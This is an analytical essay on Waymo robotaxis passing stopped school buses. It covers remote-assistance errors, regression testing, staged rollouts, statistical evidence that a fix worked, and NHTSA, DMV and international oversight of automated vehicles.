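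School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Waymo brought two cars and collected data on different light patterns, which suggests that its engineers suspected the cars had trouble recognising the signals. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards.

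### A wrong answer from Michigan

The immediate cause of one of the later passes is public. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin just before 8 am on 12 January. A school bus had stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

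The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless cars from a distance. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, one of them following the Waymo.

In this pass the software did the right thing until a human assistant gave it wrong information. On video it would still look like the September passes, in which a car stops and then sets off too early. Neither better predictions nor a different priority between waiting and making way could have prevented it. In March the NTSB was still determining the probable cause, including why the assistant gave that answer.

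The design of the question matters because a wrong "No" can put a car among children, while a wrong "Yes" only delays the passengers. Suppose cars send assistants 1,000 questions a week about active buses, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" once in 200 times. Five cars a week would then pass a stopped bus. If a car moved only after two assistants had answered "No", and their errors were independent, that would fall to one car every 40 weeks. The real improvement would be smaller, since both assistants would be looking at the same unclear picture.

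Asking for more confirmation can cause delays. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars asked remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to cross junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that from about 5 pm the requests far exceeded their usual volume and replies took longer, so cars stood waiting. An operator therefore has to test how remote assistance performs under load, as well as its accuracy. It can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal work and measure their error rate and response time.

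The vehicle should also log every question, answer and delay. Without the log of 12 January, investigators would probably have looked first for a fault in the driving software.

### Testing a release before the fleet gets it

A regression test repeats a scenario that earlier software handled correctly, to check whether the new release still does. For school buses, many of the scenarios can come from known incidents. The car should approach a bus from a side street, as one did in Atlanta, and from the opposite direction on a wide road, as in Austin. The tester should vary the make of bus, the pattern of lights and the length of the stop, and include other drivers who pass the bus illegally. In at least one scenario, a remote assistant should give the wrong answer.

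To pass, the car must do what the law requires and stay where it is until the school bus's lights are off and its stop arm is in. It must then set off within a few seconds, but still give way if the bus is trying to pull out. The time limit prevents developers from passing the test with a car that freezes near any bus.

The developer should run the whole set for every release, even those unrelated to buses, because the August release changed only predictions, as far as outsiders can tell. It also helps to list the features that can require opposite actions, such as waiting for a bus and making way for it, and to test them together. Twenty features make 190 pairs, few enough to test in a simulator.

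Recorded traffic is another source of tests. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If the number is 3,000, the fleet would have had about 21,400 encounters in the 50 days that produced the 12 citations, or about one citation in every 1,800 encounters. If the new software replayed 10,000 recorded encounters and made the mistake at that rate, it would make it between five and six times on average, and the chance of it making no mistakes would be about 0.4%.

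Many simulation tests are limited because simulated road users don't react as people do. This test is less affected, because the tester only needs to see whether the car sets off while the bus's stop arm is out, not how other road users react afterwards. The test would have to recreate whatever led the car to calculate that it was in the way, such as a queue behind the bus.

After these tests the developer installs the release in a small part of the fleet, monitors it, and then extends it to the rest. Waymo did this with the hotfix. Staged deployment limits the damage from a bad release, but a small stage is likely to miss rare faults. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation. If 5% of the fleet had tried the August release for two weeks, it would have covered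 about 200,000 miles. At the rate of citations that followed, there was an 85% chance that those vehicles would have received none, and a 19% chance even if half the fleet had tried the release.

The developer therefore shouldn't wait for citations at this stage. It can search the logs for any car that moved while a stop arm was out, whether or not it passed the bus, and have someone watch each case. Keeping the old release in the rest of the fleet makes the comparison fair, because both releases drive in the same cities and weather. If each release covers half the encounters, all six bad cases would come from the new one by chance only once in 64 times. The developer should decide in advance how many such cases will halt the rollout, because once it is under way everybody involved will want it to continue.

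### How many miles show that a fix worked

The 12 citations came in 50 days. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered about 14.3 million miles in that time, so the rate was 0.84 citations per million miles.

Suppose Waymo claims that the hotfix cut this to a tenth, or 0.084 per million miles. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is

P(no incidents) = e^(−rate × distance)

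To be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 0.084 incidents per million miles, a checker needs a distance over which a fleet still at that rate would have only a 5% chance of having no incidents. Since e^−3 is about 0.05, the distance is 3/0.084 million miles, or about 36 million. At two million miles a week, this takes 18 weeks.

| Claim | Incidents seen | Distance needed for 95% confidence |
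|---|---|---|
| The rate has fallen at all | 0 | 3.6 million miles |
| The rate has fallen tenfold | 0 | 36 million miles |
| The rate has fallen tenfold | 1 | 56 million miles |

A company can thus show some improvement within two weeks, but showing a large improvement takes months, and a single incident adds another ten weeks. In Waymo's case, evidence against an improvement appeared almost at once. By 1 December the company had received its 20th Austin citation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

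These distances are based on a rate of exactly 0.84, but 12 citations are a small sample, and a true rate anywhere between about 0.43 and 1.47 could easily have produced them. At a true rate of 0.43, a tenfold fall would take around 69 million miles to detect. Citations also undercount the passes, because somebody has to record the car and send in the evidence. The first case on Waymo's own list led to no citation.

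### Counting encounters instead of miles

Miles are a poor measure of exposure because a car can only pass a stopped school bus where there is one. If Waymo doubled its mileage by adding freeway trips, and its cars still passed as many stopped buses, the rate per mile would halve even though nothing had improved. Summer holidays have the same effect. If ten weeks of an 18-week period were holiday, the fleet could drive 36 million miles without an incident, 20 million of them with hardly a school bus on the road.

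If the citation rate is measured per encounter, those ten weeks add almost nothing. At 3,000 encounters a week and one citation per 1,800 encounters, it takes about 53,000 encounters without a citation, or 18 weeks of term, to show that the rate has fallen tenfold. An encounter should count only if the bus's signals were active and the car was legally required to stop.

The violation rate also depends on who does the counting. If the car's software fails to recognise a bus, it won't log an encounter, so the worst failures will be missing from both the violations and the encounters counted. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so a checker could find the missed encounters by matching the buses' records of time and place with the cars'. A city without such cameras will report few violations even if the cars commit many.

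Comparisons with human drivers need the same care. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers who passed its buses, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of them. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. He argued that people learn from a fine, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the offence. But a fleet meets far more buses than one commuter does, so repeated citations don't show that it drives worse than people. Showing that would require the rate of illegal passes per bus encountered for both groups, which nobody appears to have published.

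Waymo has answered questions about the school buses by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that the company is using this record to excuse a danger it could avoid. He has a point, because although a good average is a reason to keep the service running, a school district can't use it to check whether a particular fault has been fixed, and none of these passes involved a crash that could have changed it.

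### The second federal inquiry

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, and in this one the agency is examining whether the 2025 hotfix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason for opening it, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

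This shows that the problem continued, but the hotfix may still have had an effect, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 30 in the 50 weeks after, 60% of them would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number fell from 2.2 to 0.6.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin but marks the total as confidential. By late January, the two districts had reported about 33 passes, roughly 25 of them from before 20 November. If NHTSA counted all of these, most of its later incidents must have happened after January or never appeared in the press.

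Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). There were about 21 weeks of school between the start of April and the query. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have covered 42 million miles in those weeks. Driving that far without a citation would be enough to support the claim that the citation rate had fallen tenfold since autumn 2025.

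This depends on Waymo's statement being complete, which no independent source has confirmed, and on most of the driving being where buses have cameras. It also wouldn't show that the hotfix worked, because cars were still passing buses two months later. If the problem has gone, later changes probably fixed it, and NHTSA's inquiry may reveal which ones.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Another Waymo recall shows why comparing releases isn't enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022.

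Like the buses, the car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. In this case, though, no update had introduced the fault, so a tester who compared each release with the one before would have found no change. To find a fault like this, somebody has to add floods to the test scenarios, using weather records or the experience of local drivers.

Waymo also addressed the two problems differently, changing how the car chooses what to do around buses but limiting where and when it may drive because of floods. On the day of the flooding incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. In May it was still developing the final remedy, which NHTSA told it to describe in an amended report.

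A restriction is a good first response because it takes effect within hours. But it does not change how the software behaves, so a car that meets a burst water main on a dry day could do what the first one did. An operator using such an interim remedy should count how often floods occur outside the restricted times and places.

Waymo did not take the same approach with school buses. Austin had asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm on school days, and the district says it refused. Those hours include both rush hours, so the restriction would have cost far more than avoiding some wet roads. Still, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Before launch, while it has no revenue to lose, an operator should decide which faults will take its vehicles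 off the road.

Waymo used both remedies for freeway construction zones. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the cases near San Francisco to software that wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to detect the roadworks, or both. A checker would need to know how many cases had each cause.

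Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed in late June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred it from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

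### What outsiders can demand

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own driverless cars without prior approval from regulators, and NHTSA investigates after the cars are on the road. Its school bus investigation began with a single media report from Atlanta, so reports from outside the company can matter a great deal. A useful report includes the exact time and place, the car's number and, if possible, video from before the car reached the bus.

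NHTSA can demand much more than a member of the public. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo for:

- the number of stopped school buses that each vehicle had encountered;
- the exact software version in each incident;
- video from 30 seconds before each violation, with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users;
- every relevant design change since March 2020, and those planned for the next 120 days;
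- the role of remote assistants and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

A company that fails to answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. An operator that buys vehicles from a supplier could copy most of this list into its contract.

The public sees only part of the answers. A recall report is public and must describe the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, which is how the public learned of the conflict between waiting and making way. Replies to information requests are less open. In NHTSA's separate investigation of a Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply is blank after at least some of the questions.

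Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV. Before that, officers who stopped such a car had no driver to cite. The notices give the DMV dated cases that don't depend on a company's own monitoring, although they cover only what an officer sees. The DMV can also restrict a service, as the freeway ban shows.

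Other countries ask companies to do more before launch, including preparing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems that would make a safety case part of approval and would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. Britain's code of practice for trials asks companies to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime.

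A safety case is useful for checking releases only if it states its assumptions. The claim that a car stays stopped for school buses might rest on regression tests, the failure rate per encounter, and the assumption that a waiting car never calculates that it is blocking the bus. An engineer changing the prediction software could then look up which claims depend on it and repeat the tests for those claims. If nobody has written the assumption down, the safety case will look just as convincing after a release that makes the assumption false.
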